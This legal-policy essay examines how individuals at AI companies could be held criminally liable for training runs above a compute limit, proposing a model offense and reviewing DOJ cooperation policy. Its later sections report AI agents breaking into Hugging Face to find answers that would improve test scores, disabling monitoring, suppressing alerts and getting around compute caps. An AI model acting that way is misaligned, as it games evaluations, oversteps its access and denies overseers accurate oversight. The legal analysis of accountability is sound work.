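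The responsible officer doctrine narrows the group of people who can be held liable to those with the power to prevent the violation. Congress has written it into other laws, including the Clean Water Act, by defining "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". The doctrine suits companies with a clear hierarchy. But in an AI company where a founder, a chief scientist and a head of compute all help decide which training runs go ahead, each could argue that one of the others was responsible.

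### Naming the responsible person in advance

Britain tried to solve this problem in banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when senior bankers had been able to blame failures on other departments. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, a regulator must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulator must prove that they did not.

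The regulators have used these powers against a few senior people. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, about £82,000 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. He had not made sure that its main supplier was ready. Abarca's case is the closer parallel for AI, because the regulator held a technical manager personally responsible for inadequate checks on a complicated project. Neither case was criminal. Britain has also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to recklessly cause a bank to fail. No one is known to have been convicted of it, and its requirements are demanding, because the manager must have known of the risk, behaved far below the expected standard and caused the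 failure.

Under the UK Online Safety Act of 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an online company to provide information and to name a senior manager responsible for providing it. If the company then commits an offense, such as giving false information, the manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious of these offenses carry up to two years in prison. For certain child-protection duties, the crime is disobeying a specific Ofcom decision, so the company knows exactly what it has to do before anyone risks prosecution. Ofcom's early penalties were against companies. In October 2025, for example, it fined the forum 4chan £20,000 for ignoring an information request. No senior manager was known to have been convicted under the Act by then.

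A company that names responsible people in advance may choose someone willing to take the blame but without real influence, while the chief executive continues to make the decisions. Regulatory approval helps, because the regulator can reject a nominee who could not stop a training run. The law should also let prosecutors charge anyone else who ordered the violation.

Australian workplace manslaughter laws are simpler and punish an officer whose negligence causes a death. Slabe, who worked on introducing such offenses as a policy adviser, reports maximum sentences of up to 25 years in prison for officers. The early cases mostly involved small businesses. In 2022 a Queensland court sentenced Jeffrey Owens, who ran a motor repair business, to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months. A generator he was moving with a forklift had fallen and killed a friend who was helping him. In 2024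 a court in Victoria fined a stonemasonry company A$1.3 million after a forklift driven by its only director tipped over and killed a worker. The director pleaded guilty to a lesser safety offense and avoided prison.

In both cases the person in charge was driving the forklift, so responsibility was easy to establish. These cases provide little evidence about whether the same laws would work against the head of a company with thousands of employees.

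### Whom prosecutors reached at Volkswagen

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a better test, because it involved software, a large engineering staff and a regulator that relied on what the company told it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. American authorities exposed the scheme in 2015. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

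James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who had helped develop the software, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and cooperated with prosecutors. In August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, who had managed the company's environmental and engineering office in Michigan, had not designed the software but had helped mislead American regulators when they began asking questions in 2015. He received seven years that December. Liang's cooperation explains some of the difference between their sentences.

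American prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, in 2018. He denied wrongdoing and stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in September 2024 but stopped within weeks because of his health. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four other former managers and engineers of fraud. The former head of diesel engine development was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and the former head of drivetrain electronics to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, was the most senior person convicted in the wider scandal. He admitted fraud by negligence in 2023 and received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million.

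Nearly ten years passed between the discovery of the fraud and the Braunschweig verdicts, and the longest sentences went to people below the top level. A law requiring Winterkorn to certify personally that the cars contained no such software might have helped, because prosecutors would have had a document with his signature. They would still have needed to prove that he knew the certification was false, and to bring him to trial.

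### A model offense

The following draft assumes a national compute limit and a regulator that can inspect large clusters. It combines a narrow offense for people who control training runs, a broader one for people who deceive the regulator, and a lighter one for a named officer who was careless.

> **1.** The regulator publishes the compute limit and the method for counting compute. A model's total includes every stage of training that produced it. A new limit applies to training stages that begin at least 90 days after publication.

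The regulator can lower the limit as algorithms improve, and companies have time to adjust. Counting every stage prevents a company from resetting the total by handing a model to another team. However, if the limit were lowered, some existing models might exceed it as soon as their developers tried to retrain them, even to fix a safety problem. The regulator would need to license exceptions.

> **2.** Before starting a run expected to use more than a tenth of the limit, a company must name an officer with the authority to stop it. The regulator must approve the choice. Before the run and every month until it ends, the officer must certify which chips the run uses, how long they have run, and the compute used in earlier stages.

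This clause borrows from the Senior Managers Regime and Sarbanes-Oxley. The officer certifies facts that an inspector can check rather than an estimated total. The one-tenth threshold leaves a wide margin for bad forecasts and, unless the limit itself is very low, spares most small research groups the paperwork.

> **3.** An individual commits a crime if a run exceeds the limit without a license and the individual ordered or approved it, launched it without the company's approval, or had authority to stop it and did not. The maximum sentence is 10 years if the individual knew the run would exceed the limit or had exceeded it, and 3 years if the individual recklessly disregarded that risk.

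An engineer who only maintained the code would not be guilty under this clause, but one who secretly launched an illegal run would. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant knew the law, because clause 1 requires the regulator to publish the limit and anyone planning such a large run can be expected to check it. The 10-year maximum matches the one for knowingly certifying a false financial report. Recklessness carries a much shorter sentence than in the Sanders and Casar bill, since people who misjudge a risk are less blameworthy than people who knowingly exceed the limit.

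> **4.** An individual commits a crime by knowingly giving the regulator false information about a training run, by falsifying or destroying records to mislead the regulator, or by dividing or moving a run to hide its total. The maximum sentence is 10 years.

This clause applies to everyone, including junior engineers, because anyone can refuse to falsify a log. It would cover someone in Schmidt's position who had no part in the original violation. The maximum penalty is twice that of section 1001 and the same as for knowingly exceeding the limit. If it were lower, a person who had already exceeded the limit might have less to fear from lying about it than from admitting it.

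> **5.** If a run exceeds the limit without a license because the officer named under clause 2 failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, the officer commits a misdemeanor. The maximum sentence is one year.

Prosecutors would have to prove negligence but not knowledge, which should satisfy even the judge in *DeCoster* who took the narrower view of *Park*. Reasonable steps would include testing the automatic cutoff and following up on engineers' warnings. One year in prison will not deter an executive who expects to make a fortune from an illegal run, but that executive would usually be guilty under clause 3. Clause 5 is for officers who sign the certificates without checking them.

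> **6.** A person is not guilty under clause 3 or 5 if they reasonably relied on a measurement made by a method the regulator had approved. An officer is not guilty under clause 5 if they had no power to prevent the violation.

The first defense protects people who relied on a faulty meter, unless they had reason to think it was faulty. The second comes from *Park*. A company could try to exploit it by taking away the named officer's authority after the regulator had approved the appointment, so the regulator should be able to suspend the company's training runs until the company names someone with the power to stop them.

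## Proving who was responsible for an illegal training run

The model offense would apply to a person who approved a run knowing it would exceed the limit. But a company can exceed a limit without any employee knowing it, because different people plan the stages of training, supply the chips and launch the jobs. Prosecutors could then prove that the company exceeded the limit but have no individual to charge.

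### Three legal stages and one illegal model

Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, as in MIRI's draft treaty, and a company without a license trains a model on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as assumed earlier, the training run would reach the limit in about 29 days.

Three teams use the chips in turn. The pretraining team uses 4 × 10^23 operations in just under 12 days. A mid-training team, which continues training on code and mathematics, uses 3.5 × 10^23 in 10 days, and a reinforcement learning team uses the same amount in the same time. Each team uses less than half the limit, but the model's total is 1.1 × 10^24. The total passes the limit about a week into reinforcement learning, which continues for nearly three more days.

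The engineer who launched the reinforcement learning stage knows how large that stage is and that it started from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, but may not know how much compute went into making the checkpoint. The compute allocator granted all three compute requests and could add them up, but may see only project names and chip-hours and not realize that the three projects produced one model. The research head planned the stages and knows they belong together, but may have left the chip counts to the teams.

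A low limit on training compute makes it harder to convict top executives, because the chief executive may know the least about an illegal run. Training the whole model takes about 764,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $1.5 million at $2 an hour, or about $500,000 per stage. A large AI company might never ask its chief executive to approve such sums. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a run split the same way would cost about $150 million, and the chief executive could hardly claim not to have heard of it.

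### Agreeing to the crime, or helping with it

If the three team leaders agreed to split the training so that the regulator would not notice the total, prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy. The general federal conspiracy law carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove an agreement and at least one step toward carrying it out, and a jury can infer the agreement from how the leaders behaved. The law also covers agreements to obstruct a government agency by deceit, which would fit a plan to hide the total.

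Conspiracy law also covers people who finished their own work before the training run passed the limit. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's conviction for tax crimes his brother committed under their joint plan, some while Daniel was in prison. A pretraining leader who joined a plan to exceed the limit could likewise be guilty of an overrun that happened weeks after their work ended.

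A conspiracy needs at least two people who share the unlawful aim. If only the research head knew why the work was split, there was no conspiracy, because the team leaders believed they were following an ordinary schedule. Prosecutors could instead use a federal provision that punishes a defendant who willfully causes someone else to do something that would be a crime if the defendant did it. The research head could then be guilty even if every engineer was innocent.

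Aiding and abetting fits the engineer better. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which concerned a shooting during a drug deal, the Supreme Court held that a person can be convicted of aiding an armed crime only if they knew about the gun early enough to walk away. If the allocator warns the engineer on the fifth day of reinforcement learning that the model will pass the limit on the eighth, an engineer who keeps restarting the job after hardware failures is helping with full knowledge and time to stop. That would not be true of an engineer who first hears about the violation two days after the job ends.

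The model offense deliberately leaves out engineers who only maintain the code, but prosecutors might still charge them under the federal aiding law, which applies to federal crimes generally. A legislature that wants to spare these engineers should also exclude them from accomplice liability, except where they lied or hid the run.

### Avoiding the total

A research head who never added up the stages of a training run might be called willfully blind. The leading case on willful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. A Hong Kong company bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then asked an American lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it had copied SEB's fryer. He missed SEB's patent and approved the design.

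The Supreme Court ruled that the company knew enough to be liable. Drawing on criminal law, it held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it, so recklessness is not enough.

A research head who asked a lawyer whether a stage of 3.5 × 10^23 operations was legal, without mentioning the two earlier stages, would be in much the same position as the fryer company. The same is true of a research head who suspected an overrun and had the totals removed from a shared dashboard. One who was too busy to ask would probably not be in that position, even if a more careful person would have asked. The chief executive would be even harder to hold liable, because a general preference for short briefings does not prove that the executive believed this particular model was over the limit.

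### Pooling what employees knew

A court may be able to treat a company on trial as knowing everything its employees knew between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 each. The customer had made them by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. An appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and that a company's knowledge is the sum of those parts.

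On that reasoning, the AI company knew that its model had used 1.1 × 10^24 operations, because its employees knew the size of each stage and which model it belonged to. Some courts have been more cautious. In a 2010 civil fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, another federal appeals court refused to let jurors infer a guilty state of mind by combining what different employees innocently knew. Combining employees' knowledge is easier to defend as proof that a company knew a plain fact, such as a total, than as proof that it intended to break the law.

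Courts do not combine what several people knew to convict one of them, so a figure that only the allocator saw does not make the research head guilty. A court could therefore convict the company of a knowing violation but acquit all four people on the same evidence.

What each of them could be convicted of under the model offense depends on a few details:

| Person | On the facts so far | Evidence that would change the result | Possible conviction |
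|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Nothing | A warning before the limit was passed, after which the engineer kept the job going | Aiding and abetting, unless the law excludes engineers |
| Compute allocator | Probably nothing | A spreadsheet that adds up the three stages | Knowingly approving the run, up to 10 years |
| Research head | Recklessness, if aware of a serious risk of an overrun; up to 3 years | An instruction to split the work or hide the totals | Knowing violation or evasion, up to 10 years |
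| Chief executive | Nothing, unless also the named officer | A specific warning that the chief executive ignored | Knowingly failing to stop the run, up to 10 years |

A named officer who was merely careless could face the one-year misdemeanor without having known anything.

### Evidence inside an AI company

AI companies record a great deal about what their computers do. For example, a job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, normally logs every job. Investigators would find it much harder to establish what people were thinking than to establish which jobs ran.

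| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Which account started each job, on how many chips and for how long | Who was using the account and whether they knew about the other jobs |
| Checkpoint records | That each stage continued training the same model | Who understood the connection |
| Budget approvals | Who granted the chips and what the request said | Whether that person added up the requests |
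| Chat messages and emails | What people knew and why they acted | Conversations in person and deleted messages |
| Declarations to the regulator | What a named person told the government, and when | Whether that person knew it was false |

The prosecution would also need performance records, because the logs show how many chips ran and for how long, but not how much of their capacity they used. If the chips in the example had run 10 percent slower than assumed, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^23, just under the limit.

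Messages are often the best evidence of what executives and engineers knew, but they are easily lost. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, the judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employee chats, which its software deleted after 24 hours. He told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. That was a civil case against a company, and a criminal court is unlikely to let jurors infer one engineer's guilt from messages that the employer's software deleted. But prosecutors can charge anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

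American prosecutors can demand a company's records even from employees who refuse to talk. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if the contents would incriminate that person, who can still refuse to testify about their own conduct. Legal advice is usually confidential, unless the client sought it to further a crime. Unless someone cooperates, prosecutors may therefore have every log from the cluster but no witness to explain why the work was split.

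### Duties that would close the gaps

As the simplest fix, a legislature could require each checkpoint to include a running total of the compute used so far, signed by the team handing over the checkpoint. The reinforcement learning engineer would then see 7.5 × 10^23 before starting, and could work out that another 3.5 × 10^23 would break the limit.

An automatic warning would help prove what people higher up knew. If the system notified the allocator, the research head and the named officer at 80 percent of the limit, the warning would reach them about a day and a half into reinforcement learning, leaving almost six days to stop the job or apply for a license. They could hardly claim ignorance afterward, provided the system recorded that they had received and opened the warning.

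The model offense should require a new certificate before each stage, including the total from earlier stages. Otherwise, if the company called all three stages one run, the monthly certificate could fall due on day 30, a day after the model had passed the limit.

Companies would also have to launch large jobs from individual rather than shared accounts, and keep the logs, approvals and related messages. Five years is a sensible minimum for keeping them, because that is the usual time limit for bringing federal charges. The model offense punishes people who falsify or destroy records, but not a company that never makes any. Without a penalty for failing to make records, a company that kept careful ones would expose its staff to more risk than a company that kept none.

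Records can also protect people. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert about AI agents, advises companies to write down each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risk assessment and who approved it. According to the alert, a documented analysis can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness. The record also gives prosecutors the approver's name, so a company might ask a junior employee to sign. The law should require approval from someone with the authority to refuse.

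These duties work best when the company trains everything in one place. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says that a cloud provider can fairly easily detect a training run split among its own data centers, but that nobody can see the whole run when the customer uses several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this practice "compute structuring" and warns that newer training methods make it more feasible. The developer should therefore have to keep a total of the compute it uses, and providers should keep their own records so that an inspector can check that total.

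### When an AI agent launches the run

Suppose the research head tells an AI agent to improve the model's coding score by Friday and gives it access to the scheduler. The agent launches the reinforcement learning stage on its own, and no human chooses the stage's size.

A court cannot convict an AI agent because, as Krook explains, the law treats AI as software or property, without the legal capacity to act or to have a guilty mind. He traces the idea of the resulting "responsibility gap" to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that it is unfair to hold manufacturers responsible for machines whose behavior they cannot control or predict.

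It is easier to hold a person responsible when an agent exceeds a compute limit than for most things an agent might do. The research head may not be able to predict how an agent will improve a coding score, but can easily cap the number of chips it may use. A jury could well find someone reckless if they knew about the limit and gave an agent unrestricted access to a large cluster. Someone who tells the agent to exceed the limit is as guilty as if they had started the run themselves. The hard case is a person who set a reasonable cap that the agent got around, and it would be unjust to imprison that person.

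Investigators also have to connect the agent to a person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this "thin" identification and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. An agent can copy itself and delegate work to other companies' agents, and some of those agents may no longer exist by the time police investigate. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, run by AIs but owned by identifiable humans, that would attach a digital certificate to everything it does. The certificate would lead investigators to the owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

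A certificate proves who owned an agent, but not what the owner knew. A standard based on what someone could reasonably have prevented is close to negligence, so it would support only a light penalty. For training runs, it might be enough to have a simpler rule that an agent may not start a job above a certain size until a named person approves it. Prosecutors could then examine that person's decision.

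Agents could also make the records less reliable. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If an agent suppressed the 80 percent warning, the warning could not prove that the officer knew anything. Companies should keep a copy of the logs where their agents cannot change it.

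### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion is the best real test so far, although it involved hacking rather than the breach of a compute limit. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, and its agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to find answers that would improve their scores. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

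OpenAI's staff do not seem to have known about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer, and five days after the disclosure it announced that the agents were its own. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

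To charge an individual, a prosecutor would therefore have to focus on decisions made before the attack: who designed the test, who approved the reduced safeguards, and who saw any warnings. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks. If one manager received them all and let the tests continue, that manager would resemble the research head who ignored the running total, but if six people each received one, the case would be more like that of the three training teams.

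The public knows far more about the agents than about these people. Cohen and colleagues put the number of actions in the attack at about 17,000. Senator Josh Hawley complained that outside auditors had "limited visibility" into the circumstances leading to the attack (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). In September he asked OpenAI for internal communications and its leaders' reasons for their decisions, which is the evidence a case against an individual would need.

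### Whether hacking law covers it

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal hacking law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", the reports on the incident would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's comparison describes well how serious the conduct was, but it does not answer Slabe's point that software has no guilty mind for the law to attribute to OpenAI.

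Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Johnson also quotes the department's policy, which requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to break into Hugging Face, and apparently nobody there knew they were doing it.

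Cohen and colleagues are more willing to consider a charge. They point to a provision that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. They argue that running a capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and some connection to the outside world could be reckless. But under the wording they quote, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must be intentional.

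Another cited case is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant to cause damage. But Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside a test. The case helps prosecutors when a defendant sent an agent to break into a system and then lost control of it, but it is much less useful against someone who meant to keep the agent contained.

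Others argue that each new incident weakens the developers' defense. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to experience such a hack could say it did not know its agents might do this. He thinks another hack after several incidents would be at least a knowing violation. Some facts support him. Anthropic disclosed within days that its own models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. OpenAI told California investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27.

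Kajunju is probably right about recklessness but wrong about knowledge. A manager who has read about 80 incidents knows that another is a serious risk, so running the next test may be reckless. But if 1 test in 100 leads to an escape, the manager does not know that the next one will. Past incidents count against someone only if that person had heard of them. They are more useful in civil negligence cases, where frequent breaches make the next one easier to call foreseeable, as the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports.

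A new offense could avoid much of this argument. If the law required a named person to approve any hacking test with reduced safeguards, and to certify that the test had no route to outside systems, prosecutors could examine that person's decision without having to prove that anyone intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### The investigations and lawsuits

State officials acted first. On August 4, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face hack, including any notes the agent had left for future versions of itself (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. Delaware's Department of Justice has also served one (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

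On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California law. It wants a court order barring the company and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and does not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies partly on AB 316, a California law that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm on its own. That rule helps people who sue a company, but a criminal case against an employee would still require proof of a guilty mind.

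California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. His complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". The state wants a court to order changes and take any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That would come to $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, though it might count them very differently.

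OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. If so, investigators may still lack the approvals and messages that could show who was responsible.

### Whether anyone faces personal liability

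California named only the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants. As of early December 2026, no individual is publicly known to face charges or a criminal investigation over the intrusion. A confidential investigation is possible, since American prosecutors often work in secret before bringing charges.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes closest to being a personal target. The Alabama Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), names him in its title, but the subpoena it announces was for the company. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, but declining is not evidence of a crime.

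The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable in a civil suit over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused its users. Florida's separate criminal investigation concerns OpenAI and the university shooting.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Such a law could fill the gap that Bailey identified, but convicting a company under it would not convict any of its employees.

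## How US prosecutors get companies to identify the individuals

Investigators who want to know who planned an illegal training run need the company's internal messages and people who can explain them. Prosecutors can subpoena documents, but they may then have to search through millions of them. They therefore offer to reduce the company's penalty, or not to charge it, if it identifies the people responsible and hands over the evidence against them. Lawyers call the lighter treatment cooperation credit, and a decision not to charge a declination.

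Since 2015, the Department of Justice has asked companies to identify much the same kinds of individuals, but it now offers more in return. The annual number of white-collar prosecutions has fallen by about 40% over that period.

### How the exchange works

A company that suspects a crime usually hires an outside law firm to investigate. The lawyers collect emails and chats, then interview employees. They begin each interview by warning the employee that they represent only the company, which may pass on whatever the employee says. Anyone can refuse to answer the FBI's questions, but a private employer can usually dismiss an employee who refuses to answer its lawyers. The company can therefore learn things that prosecutors could not.

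When a company identifies the individuals involved, prosecutors save months of work and the company may avoid a conviction. The Department of Justice also has a reason to spare companies, because prosecuting them can hurt blameless investors and employees, as its *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* acknowledges.

Prosecutors who press a company too hard can damage their cases against its employees. In the 2000s they pressed the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters, and KPMG stopped paying the legal fees of employees facing charges. In 2008 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 people because the government had interfered with their right to a lawyer. In 2019 a judge found that the government had effectively outsourced its investigation of interest-rate manipulation at Deutsche Bank to the bank's lawyers. The lawyers had interviewed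 a trader, Gavin Black, who would have lost his job if he had refused. The judge ruled that the government had compelled his statements, but she let his conviction stand because prosecutors had not used them against him. An appeals court later overturned the conviction for lack of evidence.

### From the Yates memo to the "first priority"

In September 2015, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates told prosecutors not to give a company any cooperation credit unless it disclosed every relevant fact about the individuals involved, regardless of their seniority. Her memo, *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing* (Yates, 2015), also denied credit to a company that "declines to learn of such facts", so a company could not protect its executives by avoiding a proper investigation.

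Yates also told prosecutors to investigate individuals from the start, and they could not normally promise individuals immunity as part of a company's settlement. Before settling, they needed a plan for the individual cases, and if they decided against charging someone, they had to write down why. Most commentary on the memo has been about whether it would work in practice, including whether it would deter misconduct and change corporate culture (Beale, 2020).

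In November 2018 Rod Rosenstein, then Deputy Attorney General, relaxed the rule so that a company could earn credit by identifying only the people "substantially involved in or responsible for" the crime. He argued that investigations should not stall while companies tracked down every minor participant, and said prosecutors had not always enforced the old rule strictly.

The narrower rule let the company decide who mattered. In the example of three training stages that together exceed the limit, a company might leave out the compute allocator, who only approved chip requests. But the allocator may be the only witness who can prove that the research head knew the total.

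In October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco restored the requirement that companies identify everyone involved, partly because she thought the 2018 rule gave them too much discretion. In September 2022 she told prosecutors to try to finish investigating individuals before they settled with the company, or at the same time. She also wanted every part of the department that prosecuted companies to publish a policy on voluntary disclosure. Covington's *DOJ Issues New Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* (2023) quotes her minimum standard for these policies, under which prosecutors would not seek a guilty plea from a company that reported its own crime, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, unless there were aggravating factors.

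In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, wrote in a memo that prosecuting individuals was the department's "first priority". He also told prosecutors that not all corporate misconduct warrants a federal criminal case. On the same day his division revised its disclosure policy. It had previously applied a presumption against charging companies that met the conditions, and it now promised not to charge them.

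Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche announced in December 2025 that a corporate enforcement policy for the whole Justice Department was coming, according to Davis Polk. The department released it on March 10, 2026. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) found it almost identical to the Criminal Division's 2025 version, so companies must still identify everyone involved.

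### The 2026 policy

The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* summarizes the policy's three tiers. The last column assumes that federal sentencing guidelines recommend a fine of at least $100 million.

| Tier | Which companies qualify | What prosecutors do | Fine in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | Those that report voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem, with no aggravating circumstances | Decline to prosecute | None |
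| Part II | Those that cooperate fully and fix the problem, but whose good-faith report does not count as voluntary or whose case has aggravating circumstances | Usually sign a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no outside monitor | $25 million to $50 million |
| Part III | All others | Choose the outcome themselves | At least $50 million |

Even a company that receives a declination has to give up its profits from the crime and compensate any victims. The department also publishes each declination.

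To count as voluntary, a company's report must reach prosecutors reasonably promptly, before they know about the misconduct and before an investigation or exposure is imminent. If an employee has complained both internally and to the Justice Department, the company can still qualify if it reports as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of the internal complaint.

The aggravating circumstances are the seriousness of the offense, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was, the severity of the harm and the company's criminal record. The Criminal Division's 2023 policy also listed the involvement of executive management and a significant profit from the crime. The list no longer includes either, so a company may now have a better chance of a declination even if its chief executive ordered the crime. The change gives the company more reason to report its chief executive, but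 it is also more lenient toward the companies that arguably deserve leniency least.

The policy does not cover price-fixing or other antitrust crimes, which remain under the Antitrust Division's leniency program. That program can give immunity to a company that confesses and to its employees who cooperate. Prosecutors can grant this immunity because they can still charge the other cartel members. If an AI company trained an illegal model alone, immunity for its employees might leave nobody to prosecute. The antitrust approach would suit a scheme in which several companies secretly pooled their chips.

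Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control* reports that the policy covers national security crimes. This could be a significant change. According to *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026), the National Security Division has long considered export control and sanctions offenses uniquely serious, and used to offer less leniency to companies that reported them.

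The Justice Department's National Security Division announced its first declination, a decision not to prosecute, under the new policy in June 2026. The case involved an alleged scheme to export products and software to a Chinese company on a US trade restriction list, according to Mayer Brown's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination* (2026). *DOJ Declines $70 Million Export Control Case* (Erskine, 2026) identifies the company that avoided prosecution as Robert Bosch, the German engineering group. An AI company that breaks a compute limit could also ask for a declination, because the policy covers all corporate crimes except antitrust violations.

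### What an AI company would have to hand over

Suppose the directors of the company in the earlier example discover that its model used 1.1 × 10^24 operations, against a limit of 10^24, and decide to report it. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the 2025 version that the current one closely follows, defines full cooperation in detail. For this company it would mean:

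- naming the engineer, the compute allocator, the research head and anyone else involved, including outside suppliers;
- giving prosecutors the scheduler logs, checkpoint records, budget approvals and messages, and explaining where each came from;
- attributing facts to their sources, so that prosecutors learn which engineer said the research head had split the run, and not merely that "staff were aware" of the total;
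- pointing out evidence it does not hold, such as a cloud provider's usage records;
- making employees available for interviews, including those overseas and, where possible, those who have left.

Employees can still refuse to incriminate themselves, and the company can keep its legal advice confidential without losing cooperation credit. So if a lawyer warned the research head that the three stages counted as one run, prosecutors might never see the advice that proves the research head knew.

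The company must also find and fix the cause of the violation. It must discipline those responsible and their supervisors, and stop staff from using disappearing messages in ways that destroy business records.

The model offense requires an officer to certify compute use to the AI regulator every month. But a company that reports an overrun only to a regulator generally does not qualify for a declination, and if the regulator tells prosecutors first, they will already know about the misconduct when the company reports to them. The company should therefore report to the regulator and prosecutors at the same time.

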